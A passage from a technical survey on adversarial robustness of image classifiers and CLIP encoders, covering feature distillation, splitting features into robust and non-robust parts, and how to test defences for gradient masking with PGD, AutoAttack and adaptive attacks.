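As in ARD, the teacher receives the clean image and the student receives the attacked one, but here the student learns to match the teacher's final embedding. This requires no labels. The teacher only needs to produce good embeddings for clean images, because it never receives attacked ones.

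This is also a pairwise penalty of the kind that Waseda and colleagues studied, but the target features come from a separate network and stay fixed while the student trains. The student therefore can't lower the loss by shrinking all its features, and training on attacked images can't shift the clean target towards their features.

The loss also covers clean images, because the allowed attacks include making no change. If every image within the attack budget has an embedding within $r$ of the original embedding, then the clean embedding has moved by at most $r$, and the clean and attacked embeddings are at most $2r$ apart.

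CLIP classifies an image by picking the class whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the image embedding. Suppose "cat" scores 0.10 higher than "dog" in the original model, and the two text embeddings are 0.8 apart. Moving the image embedding by $r$ can change the difference in scores by at most $0.8r$, so "cat" still scores higher if $r$ is below 0.125. But training only estimates $r$, because PGD may miss the worst image.

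Keeping the original embeddings allowed Schlarmann and colleagues to put their encoder into existing vision-language models without retraining the rest. The language part of these models was trained on CLIP's vectors, and adversarial training on class labels could move those vectors to values outside its training. The student also keeps CLIP's mistakes, because if the original encoder gives a clean image the wrong embedding, the student is trained to match that embedding under attack too.

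## Splitting features into robust and non-robust parts

AFD, DIAL and Robust CLIP train one set of features to stay the same under attack. This removes information that an attack can change, even if it helps the network classify clean images. Splitting methods keep that information in a separate output, so the classifier can use the rest. Most of them build on a 2019 explanation of what this fragile information is.

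### Useful features and robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that images contain patterns that predict the class well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. An ordinary classifier learns these patterns because any pattern that predicts the class helps lower its loss, whether or not a person could see it.

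Their definitions use two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

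A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

Suppose shape and texture are both features with values +1 and −1. Shape matches the label on 80% of images, so its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Texture matches on 95%, so its usefulness is 0.9. If an attack can shift shape by 0.1 and texture by 2, shape's usefulness falls to 0.5 and texture's to −1.1. Ordinary training gives more weight to texture because it predicts the label better on clean images, so an attacker can cause misclassifications by changing texture.

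This definition of robustness is weaker than invariance. Shape counts as robust even though the attack changes it slightly, and a good enough domain discriminator could detect that change.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 from which they had filtered out most of the non-robust features. They began with an adversarially trained network and took its last-layer features, $g$. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent to minimise

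$$\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2 .$$

The resulting image $x_r$ keeps the label of $x$ and nearly matches $x$ on the features that the robust network uses. The rest of the image comes from an unrelated picture, so it shouldn't predict the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table gives accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, with $L_2$ attacks.

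| Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust filter | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, non-robust filter | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under attack at the smaller budget from 4.49% to 48.20%, which supports the claim that ordinary networks are vulnerable partly because of what the data contain. The method is a much weaker defence than adversarial training, which it also needs to build the filter. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can be seen as a form of distillation.

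A second experiment tested whether non-robust features are useful on their own. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image until an ordinary network put it in a chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. For example, a picture of a cat with an invisible perturbation towards "dog" was labelled "dog". When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was still 43.7% when each class was always relabelled as the same wrong class, so that relying on the visible content would give the wrong answer.

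A small part of the score in the random version may come from robust features, because the perturbation can change those slightly too. The fixed version rules out this explanation, since robust features lower the score there. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all adversarial examples work through useful features, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of some that don't.

Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on which changes to the image the definition allows. In *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, Wang and Horne (2020) greatly raised accuracy under PGD by mixing only 10% filtered images into ordinary training batches. But networks trained entirely on filtered images did worse than ordinary ones on rotated and shifted test images. The filter came from a network trained against PGD, so it would not necessarily keep features that survive rotation.

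### Two outputs with different labels

When an attack makes a network classify an image of a cat as "dog", the image still looks like a cat. Its robust features should therefore match the label "cat" and its non-robust features the label "dog". *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference to train two representations, with a method called adversarial asymmetric training (AAT).

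One encoder produces a robust representation $z_r$ and another a non-robust one, $z_n$. A shared classifier makes three predictions: $h_s$ from both representations, $h_r$ with $z_n$ set to zero, and $h_n$ with $z_r$ set to zero. For an attacked image $x'$ that $h_s$ puts in the wrong class $\hat y$, the loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(h_s(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(h_r(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(h_n(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(h_r(x'), y) + \mathrm{CE}(h_n(x'), \hat y) .$$

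The first three terms treat the two encoders alike. The last two separate them by training the robust output to be "cat" and the non-robust output to be "dog" for the same picture. If the attack fails, training uses only the first three terms. A stronger version, AAT++, also attacks $h_r$ and $h_n$ individually and adds a similar loss term for each.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results with a WideResNet-34. The $L_\infty$ budget is 8/255, the $L_2$ budget is 0.3, and both attacks target the robust output directly.

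| Method | Clean, both outputs | Clean, robust output | $L_\infty$ PGD | $L_2$ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | – | 90.0% | 39.9% | 84.0% |
| AAT | 95.2% | 91.1% | 21.7% | 81.7% |
| AAT++ | 94.1% | 88.7% | 39.9% | 82.5% |

AAT matches the 95.1% clean accuracy of ordinary training when it uses both outputs. But its prediction then relies partly on the non-robust output, which got every image wrong under the $L_\infty$ attack. To get high clean and robust accuracy from one system, a user has to know which images are adversarial. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest treating an image as adversarial if the two outputs disagree, and then using only the robust output. On an equal mixture of clean and adversarial images, this raised the accuracy of AAT++ from 67.1% to 69.1%.

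They also compared AAT++ with the simplest alternative, training two networks separately, one normally and one adversarially. They measured the gap in accuracy under attack between the robust and non-robust outputs. Under the $L_\infty$ attack, both approaches had a gap of 39.9 points, and with a smaller network the separate pair did slightly better. Joint training had a clear advantage only under the weaker $L_2$ attack, with a gap of 77.2 points compared with 50.2 for the separate pair. In the same experiments, the robust output of a network trained on the filtered datasets of Ilyas and colleagues had zero accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack.

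An example in the appendix shows why discarding non-robust features costs clean accuracy. Seven features each give the right answer 80% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote of all seven is right 96.7% of the time. If an attacker can reverse four of them, the vote is always wrong. A vote of the other three is right 89.6% of the time, with or without an attack. (The paper gives 94.4% and 88.0%, because its formula counts some outcomes more than once.)

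### Splitting by class and by channel

Other methods divide features by how they relate to the class. In *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) assume that a network mixes robust and non-robust representations. Their network, DRRDN, extracts the robust ones from clean and attacked images and aligns them. In *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe DRRDN as splitting features into class-specific and class-irrelevant ones. They also cite a 2021 method that uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to divide the image itself into a class-essential and a class-redundant part.

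A feature can be relevant to the class without being robust. In the earlier example, texture predicts the class on 95% of clean images, so a split by class relevance alone would keep it among the features that the classifier uses. Removing it requires another mechanism, such as DRRDN's alignment of clean and attacked representations.

Kim, Lee and Ro (2021), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, sort the existing channels of an adversarially trained network instead of training new outputs. An information bottleneck limits how much a representation can carry about its input while keeping what predicts the label. Kim and colleagues apply it by adding noise to the features $Z$ of the last convolutional layer and adjusting the noise level $\sigma_k$ of each channel for each image. They minimise

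$$\mathrm{CE}\left(f_{l+}(Z + \sigma \cdot \epsilon),\, y\right) + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_k \left(r_k - 1 - \ln r_k\right),$$

where $f_{l+}$ is the rest of the network, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $r_k$ is the natural variance of channel $k$ divided by its noise variance. A channel counts as robust if its noise variance $\sigma_k^2$ ends up above the largest natural variance of any channel. The reasoning is that a channel that tolerates that much noise should also tolerate an attack. All other channels count as non-robust, so every channel falls on one side or the other.

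Keeping only one group of channels had a dramatic effect. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16, a common 16-layer network.

| Channels used | Clean | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.73% | 44.71% | 40.32% |
| Robust | 99.87% | 99.38% | 99.85% |
| Non-robust | 34.82% | 20.64% | 13.66% |

Kim and colleagues chose the channels for each picture using its clean version and true label, then applied the same choice to the attacked version. This selection leaks information about the correct class, which is why the robust channels also do 20 points better than the whole network on clean images. A defender has neither the label nor the clean copy at test time, so these are not defence scores. The experiment does suggest that some channels still support the right class after an attack. Kim and colleagues also used the split to build an attack that amplifies the gradients of the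 non-robust channels.

### Three encoders

The 2023 method of Wang, Deng and colleagues adds a third kind of feature, called domain-specific, which holds evidence about whether an image was attacked. A shared extractor turns the clean image into intermediate features $f$ and the attacked copy into $f'$. Three small encoders turn these into robust, non-robust and domain-specific features. Each encoder has a different combination of training objectives.

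| Features | Class on clean images | Class on attacked images | Domain discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, $z_r$ | Right | Right | Fails |
| Non-robust, $z_{nr}$ | Right | Wrong | Fails |
| Domain-specific, $z_{ds}$ | No goal | No goal | Succeeds |

The robust encoder has a pairwise penalty of its own, based on the angle between clean and attacked features:

$$L_{\text{dist}} = 1 - \frac{|z_r \cdot z_r'|}{\|z_r\|_2\, \|z_r'\|_2} .$$

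This ignores length, so it does not penalise an attack that only halves the length of the robust feature vector. As printed, it also ignores a complete reversal of direction, because of the absolute value. The classification loss should prevent such a reversal, since the same classifier has to give both vectors the same class.

That classifier receives four vectors for each image: $z_r$, $z_r'$, $z_{nr}$ and $z_{nr}'$. The loss for each is ordinary cross-entropy with the true label, but for $z_{nr}'$, training multiplies the gradient that reaches the non-robust encoder by $-\lambda$, as in gradient reversal. The encoder therefore learns to give the attacked image non-robust features that lower the classifier's predicted probability of the true class.

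AAT instead gives the non-robust output a particular wrong class to predict, so its loss is lowest when that class has a probability of 1. Wang, Deng and colleagues' encoder is trained to increase cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, so only the other losses keep the cross-entropy from growing indefinitely.

The discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that a feature vector came from a clean image. It trains on all three kinds of features:

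$$L_{\text{bce}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log D(z)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[\log(1 - D(z'))\right].$$

The three encoders are then updated while the discriminator stays fixed. The domain-specific encoder minimises this loss on its own features, making them easier to recognise. The robust and non-robust encoders maximise it on theirs to make them harder to recognise. Maximising the loss gives these two encoders little signal when the discriminator is very confident, as in gradient reversal but unlike AFD's loss for its extractor.

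Two further terms keep the split from being trivial. A decoder $R$ rebuilds the intermediate features from all three outputs, with the loss

$$L_{\text{res}} = \left\| R([z_r, z_{nr}, z_{ds}]) - f \right\|_1$$

for the clean image and the same for the attacked one. Without it, an encoder could meet its own goals by discarding anything inconvenient. The last term is a KL divergence between each pair of outputs, which Wang, Deng and colleagues include so that the three depend on one another as little as possible. They give no formula for it. A divergence between two features' distributions does not measure dependence, because two copies of the same feature have a divergence of zero although each determines the other.

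Wang, Deng and colleagues also vary the attack so that the robust features do not overfit to one version of PGD. For each batch, they draw a budget between 8 and 12, with 8, 16, 24 or 32 steps of size 2 to 4. A budget of 12 is well above the usual 8 for CIFAR-10, and this alone could make the network more robust.

At test time, an image needs to pass only through the extractor, the robust encoder and the classifier. The domain-specific encoder and the discriminator can serve as an attack detector.

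To check that the robustness comes from the features rather than the classifier, Wang, Deng and colleagues replaced the classifier with a vote among the 50 nearest training images in feature space. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD attack was 58.1%, compared with 58.0% for the original classifier. In two-dimensional plots of frog images, robust features from clean and attacked copies occupied the same region, while non-robust features formed separate groups.

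Both results are consistent with the intended split, but neither shows how much the split contributes. The paper has no comparison that removes only the non-robust and domain-specific encoders.

### How splitting differs from invariance

A small example shows how each approach divides the evidence between the robust and non-robust parts. Let shape and texture both be +1 for a clean cat and −1 for a clean dog. The attack flips the sign of texture and leaves shape unchanged.

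| Image | Shape | Texture | Shape × texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Attacked cat | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Clean dog | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Attacked dog | −1 | +1 | −1 |

An invariance method trains one representation to contain no trace of the attack, so in the shape and texture example it would keep shape and discard texture. A splitting method keeps both, but puts the trace of the attack and the fragile class evidence in separate outputs. In the three-encoder method, shape would be the robust feature, texture the non-robust feature, and their product the domain-specific feature. The product is +1 for every clean image and −1 for every attacked one, and contains no information about the class. The classifier then uses only shape, as it would after successful invariance training.

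The example also shows how the three-encoder method can train non-robust features to fool the discriminator even though they have to behave differently under attack. Texture meets both requirements because the attack swaps its values between cats and dogs, and a discriminator without class labels can't detect this. The swap would be a failure in an invariance method, but here the non-robust encoder is supposed to produce it. Giving the discriminator the class label, as AFD does, would prevent the swap.

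However, the outputs cannot be completely independent. On clean images, shape and texture are always equal. Any two features that predict the class well on clean images must be statistically dependent, because each gives information about the class and therefore about the other.

In practice the two approaches overlap. The robust encoder of Wang, Deng and colleagues trains with a pairwise penalty, an adversarial loss from a discriminator, and a classification loss on clean and attacked images. Without the other two encoders, the method would look much like DIAL with a pairwise penalty added. A white-box attacker can attack only one path, from the extractor through the robust encoder to the classifier. The other two encoders can make that path more robust only by changing how it trains.

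Splitting features keeps the fragile ones available, so AAT can add texture back when a user is confident that an image is clean. An invariance method removes texture permanently.

### Earlier explicit splits

Wang, Deng and colleagues list four earlier approaches, including AFD, ARN and DRRDN, and write that "None of them explicitly disentangle robust and non-robust features." This is true of AFD and ARN, which train no separate non-robust output, but harder to accept for DRRDN, whose paper describes the problem as one of entangled robust and non-robust representations.

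They discuss Kim and colleagues' channel selection separately, and object that the robust features it extracts are "not purified". A channel can indeed contain both robust and non-robust evidence, and keeping or dropping the whole channel cannot separate them. But Kim and colleagues do explicitly divide the features into a robust part and a non-robust part, which add up to the original.

AAT is a clearer counterexample, which Wang, Deng and colleagues do not discuss. Three years earlier, it trained two encoders with different labels for the same attacked image. *Learning to Disentangle Robust and Vulnerable Features for Adversarial Detection* (2019) split features even earlier, giving each class its own variational autoencoder with separate robust and vulnerable variables. It uses the robust variables to predict the class and the vulnerable ones to detect whether the image was attacked.

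The 2023 method therefore wasn't the first explicit split. Compared with AAT, it adds the domain-specific output, the discriminator and the reconstruction term.

### Repairing fragile features

Some researchers try to repair non-robust features rather than suppress them, arguing that features disturbed by an attack may still contain useful cues. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) traces this line of work. Earlier researchers found that non-robust features often concentrate in particular channels, and they suppressed those channels separately for each image. Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), a 2023 module that fits into existing networks, instead separates robust activations from non-robust ones and adjusts the non-robust ones.

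Later papers apply the idea to other ways of splitting features. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) divides features by frequency, on the grounds that attacks mainly target high-frequency ones. It adjusts the high-frequency part with a three-layer network, then recombines it with the low-frequency part. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) does something similar for systems that receive several views of the same object. It passes the adversarial features of each view through a small network, trains the network so that its output predicts the true class, and adds that output to the clean features.

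Repairing the non-robust features makes the two parts less distinct. Once the corrected features return to the classifier, an attacker can target them again, along with the module that corrected them. Tests of such a defence therefore have to include attacks through the whole system, as with ARN.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement*, use the fragile part only during training. Their method shares its initials with Adversarial Feature Desensitization but works differently. It fine-tunes an ordinary trained network on attacked images for 20 epochs, which takes far less computation than adversarial training from scratch. They found that the distance between clean and attacked features tended to grow during training in three existing fine-tuning methods. They attribute this to "confused" features, which the attack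 has altered and fine-tuning does not remove.

Two linear layers, $D_1$ and $D_2$, receive the features of the attacked image and produce an intrinsic part $f_1$ and a confused part $f_2$. Training has three losses:

$$L_1 = \mathrm{CE}(\omega f_2, y'), \qquad L_2 = -\mathrm{Dist}(f_1, \mathrm{sg}(f_2)), \qquad L_3 = \mathrm{CE}(\omega f_1, y) + \gamma\, \mathrm{Dist}(f_1, \mathrm{sg}(g_0(x))) .$$

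Here $\omega$ is the final linear classifier, $y'$ is the wrong class it scores highest, $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient, and $g_0$ is the original network's frozen feature extractor. The first loss trains only $D_2$, so that $f_2$ predicts the wrong class. The second pushes $f_1$ away from $f_2$. The third trains $f_1$ to predict the right class and to match the clean image's original features, much as Robust CLIP matches the original embedding.

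After training, $D_2$ is no longer needed. $D_1$ and the classifier are both linear, so they can be multiplied into a single matrix, and the finished network has the same size and structure as before. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues report better results than earlier fine-tuning methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The finished network uses a single representation, which makes it closer to an invariance method than to AAT.

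### Are the two kinds of feature separable?

All these methods assume that robust and non-robust evidence can be separated. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that the two are often entangled in images. A non-robust feature could respond to a dataset artefact unrelated to what a person sees, but it could also respond to a small part of something visible, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Such a feature is fragile because an attacker can alter a small detail with only a slight change to the image, yet the detail belongs to the same pattern that robust features respond to.

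They tested this by combining the two constructions of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on images with adversarial perturbations and wrong labels, so that only non-robust features were useful for learning. Then they tested these networks on images filtered through an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should be no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for filters trained with different $L_2$ budgets.

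| Wrong labels in training | Original test set | Budget 1/4 | Budget 1/2 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Fixed for each class | 21.9% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

The second row is the stricter test because any robust features those networks had learned would point to the wrong class and push accuracy below 10%. Springer and colleagues therefore treat the scores as a lower bound on the effect of entangled features. On CIFAR-10, that bound is only three or four points above chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%, the same kind of network scored between 21.8% and 24.4% across several filter strengths.

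Springer and colleagues also reasoned that if changing a robust pattern changes the fragile details inside it, attacks computed on a robust network should transfer well to ordinary ones. They found that robust networks were better sources of transferable attacks than ordinary networks.

Some non-robust evidence may remain in the test images because the filter is imperfect, rather than because of entanglement. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure cannot ensure that features outside the robust network become useless. But if this were the whole explanation, a more robust filter should leave less of this evidence, and on CIFAR-10 the scores hardly changed between budgets of 1/4 and 1.

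Robust and non-robust features may be entangled in an image and still be computed as separate outputs. For example, one function may depend on the overall outline of a dog's nose, and another on fine details of the same nose that an attack can reverse. A splitting method needs only the first function to keep predicting the class under attack, and the results of Springer and colleagues don't show that this is impossible.

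Entanglement is a reason not to treat the non-robust part as noise. If both parts come from the dog's nose, discarding the non-robust one loses real information about the dog. This is consistent with AAT's higher clean accuracy when it uses both outputs, and with FSR's case for repairing non-robust features. Entanglement also makes it risky to train a shared extractor to produce misleading features, because the robust output depends on the same weights. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues guard against this by updating only $D_2$ when they fit the confused features, and Wang, Deng and colleagues reverse the gradient only for the non-robust encoder.

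## Testing whether the robustness is real

Robust accuracy is the share of images on which one particular attack failed. A better attack may succeed on some of them, so the score is only an upper limit on the model's robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because one successful attack is enough to break a defence.

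"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that were claimed to have white-box robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking. Some used operations with no usable gradient, some added randomness at test time, and others ran the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not rely on masking, and its network kept 47% accuracy under attack.

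AFD, DIAL and the three-encoder method have no such components. At test time each is an ordinary network, so an attacker can compute its gradients end to end. But a network can still learn to mask its gradients, because making PGD fail lowers the training loss just as real robustness does.

### PGD with more steps and restarts

The simplest test is to run the same attack for longer. Levi and colleagues report that on SVHN, the KL form of DIAL kept 58.91% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, 55.30% under 100 and 55.11% under 1,000. The 20-step score was therefore almost four points too high, but steps beyond the first 100 made little difference. A much larger drop would mean the original attack had stopped far too early, as happened with logit pairing.

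If a network's accuracy stops falling as PGD takes more steps, the network may be robust on the remaining images, or PGD may be stuck. Croce and Hein found that the loss in ordinary PGD tends to level off after a few steps, often at a lower value than a version with an adaptive step size reaches. They therefore consider the number of steps a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Testers should also vary the step size and restart from several random points, and count the network as robust on an image only if every run fails.

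Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking. Four of them need little more than PGD:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack is probably stuck.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack succeed much more often.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, so accuracy should fall to zero.
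- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more points, finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none.

The remaining sign is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one.

### AutoAttack

More steps cannot help if very large logits have made the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as in defensive distillation. The logit-based loss in AutoAttack, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids this:

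$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} .$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If a cat image has logits of 500 for "cat", 300 for "dog" and 100 for "frog", the DLR is −200/400, or −0.5. Dividing all the logits by 100 leaves the DLR at −0.5 but raises the probability of "dog" from practically zero to 12%.

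The effect can be very large. On a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019, PGD with an adaptive step size and cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack ensemble reduced it to 40.22%. In a separate test, Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by a constant, and ordinary PGD then gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

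The four AutoAttack scores are more informative separately than together. If the DLR attack finds many adversarial examples that the cross-entropy attack misses, cross-entropy is probably the problem. Square Attack is usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10. For example, it left Mądry and colleagues' network with 53.10% accuracy, while the DLR attack left it with 44.28%. If Square Attack does best on that dataset, the gradients are therefore suspect.

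### Transfer and query attacks

A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should never do better. If it does, the white-box attack is failing. It is much less informative when the white-box attack does better, because the black-box attack may be weak.

Transfer attacks are much weaker when the substitute network is undefended, as the results for the network of Mądry and colleagues showed. The CE form of DIAL kept 88.60% accuracy on PGD images made with an undefended network, close to its clean accuracy of 89.59%, but only 65.32% on images made with an adversarially trained network. Bashivan and colleagues found a similar gap for AFD, which kept about 85% against an undefended substitute and 66.49% against one trained with TRADES.

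Query attacks need enough queries to be a serious test, so a score with no stated number of queries is difficult to interpret.

### An attack designed for the defence

A defence can show none of the five warning signs and still mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might miss cases, but later papers used it as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add, and its original paper reported none of the warning signs.

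Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Its accuracy under 10-step PGD was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with one form of it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise before each attack step, the accuracy of the network with noise fell to 44.50%. The noise had made the attack's gradients less reliable, and the network with noise was less robust than the one without it.

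AFD and DIAL add no noise at test time, so averaging gradients would not help an attacker. Testing them requires attacks designed for each defence, usually called adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all 13 published defences it studied, although almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks by the researchers who proposed them. A common mistake in those original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

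The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers, and most were close to plain gradient descent with a well-chosen loss. But no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack can't replace adaptive attacks because it is the same for every defence.

### AFD's 22-point gap

The table compares 20-step PGD with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Network size differs between papers, so only the last column can be compared across them.

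| Network | PGD | AutoAttack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFD, Wasserstein loss | 59.38% | 37.33% | 22.05 |
| AFD, ordinary loss | 44.35% | 34.46% | 9.89 |
| TRADES, in the AFD paper | 53.30% | 43.48% | 9.82 |
| Adversarial training, in the AFD paper | 40.07% | 36.14% | 3.93 |
| DIAL, KL form | 58.43% | 53.75% | 4.68 |
| Adversarial training, in the DIAL paper | 56.28% | 51.52% | 4.76 |

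Some drop in accuracy from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack is normal, because AutoAttack is stronger. DIAL's drop is almost the same as adversarial training's in the same paper, so there is no sign that its discriminator causes gradient masking. AFD's drop is more than five times its adversarial training baseline's.

A gap this large is what gradient masking would produce. AutoAttack fooled AFD on at least 22% of test images where PGD had failed, but that doesn't tell us why PGD failed. There are several possible explanations, all of them hypotheses:

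- AFD's classifier trains only on clean images, which may make it so confident that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD would test this.
- AFD may have learned to mislead attacks that follow the cross-entropy gradient, since it trained on PGD. In that case, the cross-entropy part of AutoAttack should still do badly even with rescaled logits, and the DLR attack or Square Attack should do much better.
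- Twenty steps may have been too few. If 1,000 steps with many restarts bring accuracy close to 37%, the original test was weak but the gradients were usable.
- PGD may have raised the loss successfully without changing the answer. If a network gives "cat" 20% and each of nine other classes about 9%, the loss is 1.61 and the answer is still right. If it gives "cat" 45% and "dog" 55%, the loss is only 0.80 but the answer is wrong.

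To test the last explanation, a researcher could compute the cross-entropy on the images that AutoAttack found. If it is higher there than where PGD stopped, PGD missed a better point, whereas a lower value would mean that PGD was maximising the wrong quantity. Bashivan and colleagues report only the combined AutoAttack score, so a reader cannot tell from their results which happened. They supplied trained networks with the paper, so a researcher could run these tests without retraining AFD.

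Two other results complicate the case for masking. TRADES also lost almost ten points in the AFD paper but only about 3.5 in the DIAL paper, so part of AFD's gap may come from how Bashivan and colleagues trained or tested their networks. AFD's gap is also much smaller on other datasets, with the Wasserstein version losing 7.56 points on MNIST and 4.35 on CIFAR-100. The AFD paper's settings list a gradient penalty, an extra training term that limits the discriminator's slope, only for CIFAR-10. It is unknown whether this contributed to the gap.

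Bashivan and colleagues also measured how far an attack moved the features, relative to the features' length. AFD's features moved significantly less than those of the other networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But they used PGD for this measurement too. If PGD stalls near the original image, the features will hardly move, even if another image within the budget would move them far.

### A change of training attack

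The three-encoder method of Wang and colleagues shows that a large gap can depend on the attack used in training. They trained three versions of the network on CIFAR-10.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.52% | 57.97% | 55.39% | 53.64% |
| C&W | 80.17% | 57.79% | 56.02% | 51.60% |
| PGD with the DLR loss | 87.20% | 63.28% | 50.98% | 48.30% |

The version trained with DLR has the highest accuracy under PGD and the lowest under AutoAttack. Its accuracy falls 15 points from PGD to AutoAttack, compared with 4.3 points for the version trained with ordinary PGD. Its accuracy is also 12 points lower under C&W than under PGD, which is a warning sign even without the AutoAttack result.

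The DLR attack may have been too weak for training, which would explain both the AutoAttack scores and the higher clean accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues found that when the training attack does not reliably find adversarial examples, the network does not resist stronger attacks. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and instead take the results as evidence that their method works well with different training attacks.

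### Three arguments against masking

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for concluding that the robustness of their main network does not come from masking.

Reported accuracy falls as PGD runs for longer, from 58.38% at 10 steps to 57.97% at 20 and 57.82% at 100. The small drop after 20 steps makes it unlikely that the 20-step attack stopped too early, but it can't rule out that the attack is stuck, because a stuck attack would also gain little from more steps. The decline itself is unsurprising, since extra steps can never raise accuracy if an attack keeps the best image it has found.

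They next cite a transfer attack that left accuracy at 83.04% (83.33% in their results table), far above the 57.97% under white-box PGD. This rules out masking so severe that even a weak transfer attack would beat white-box PGD. But the transfer attack was weak, since their substitute network was trained only on clean images and the attack lowered accuracy by less than half a point. AFD's Wasserstein version passes the same check despite its 22-point gap, with 84.74% under transfer and 59.38% under white-box PGD, and the version of their own network trained with DLR passes it too.

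Finally, Wang and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates the gradient by making small random changes to the input and observing the outputs. Accuracy under this attack was 80.21%. If backpropagation had been giving wrong gradients on an otherwise smooth loss surface, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did. It did not, which is some evidence against this problem. But SPSA also works poorly when the surface is flat or very jagged. They don't state how many queries they used, and the attack was not a demanding test because it lowered accuracy by only three points.

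Results from Croce and Hein show that this comparison can prove little. A 2019 network had 59.09% accuracy under adaptive PGD with cross-entropy and 64.22% under Square Attack. The query attack was weaker, just as SPSA was, yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 29.35%. A 2020 network had 56.64% accuracy under adaptive PGD and 61.30% under Square Attack, but only 34.22% under AutoAttack.

The AutoAttack score of 53.64% is much better evidence than any of the three arguments. AutoAttack includes a query attack and the DLR loss, and its score is only 4.3 points below the PGD score. The main network is therefore probably not masking its gradients much, although an adaptive attack could still lower the score.

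### Using a detector to choose the classifier

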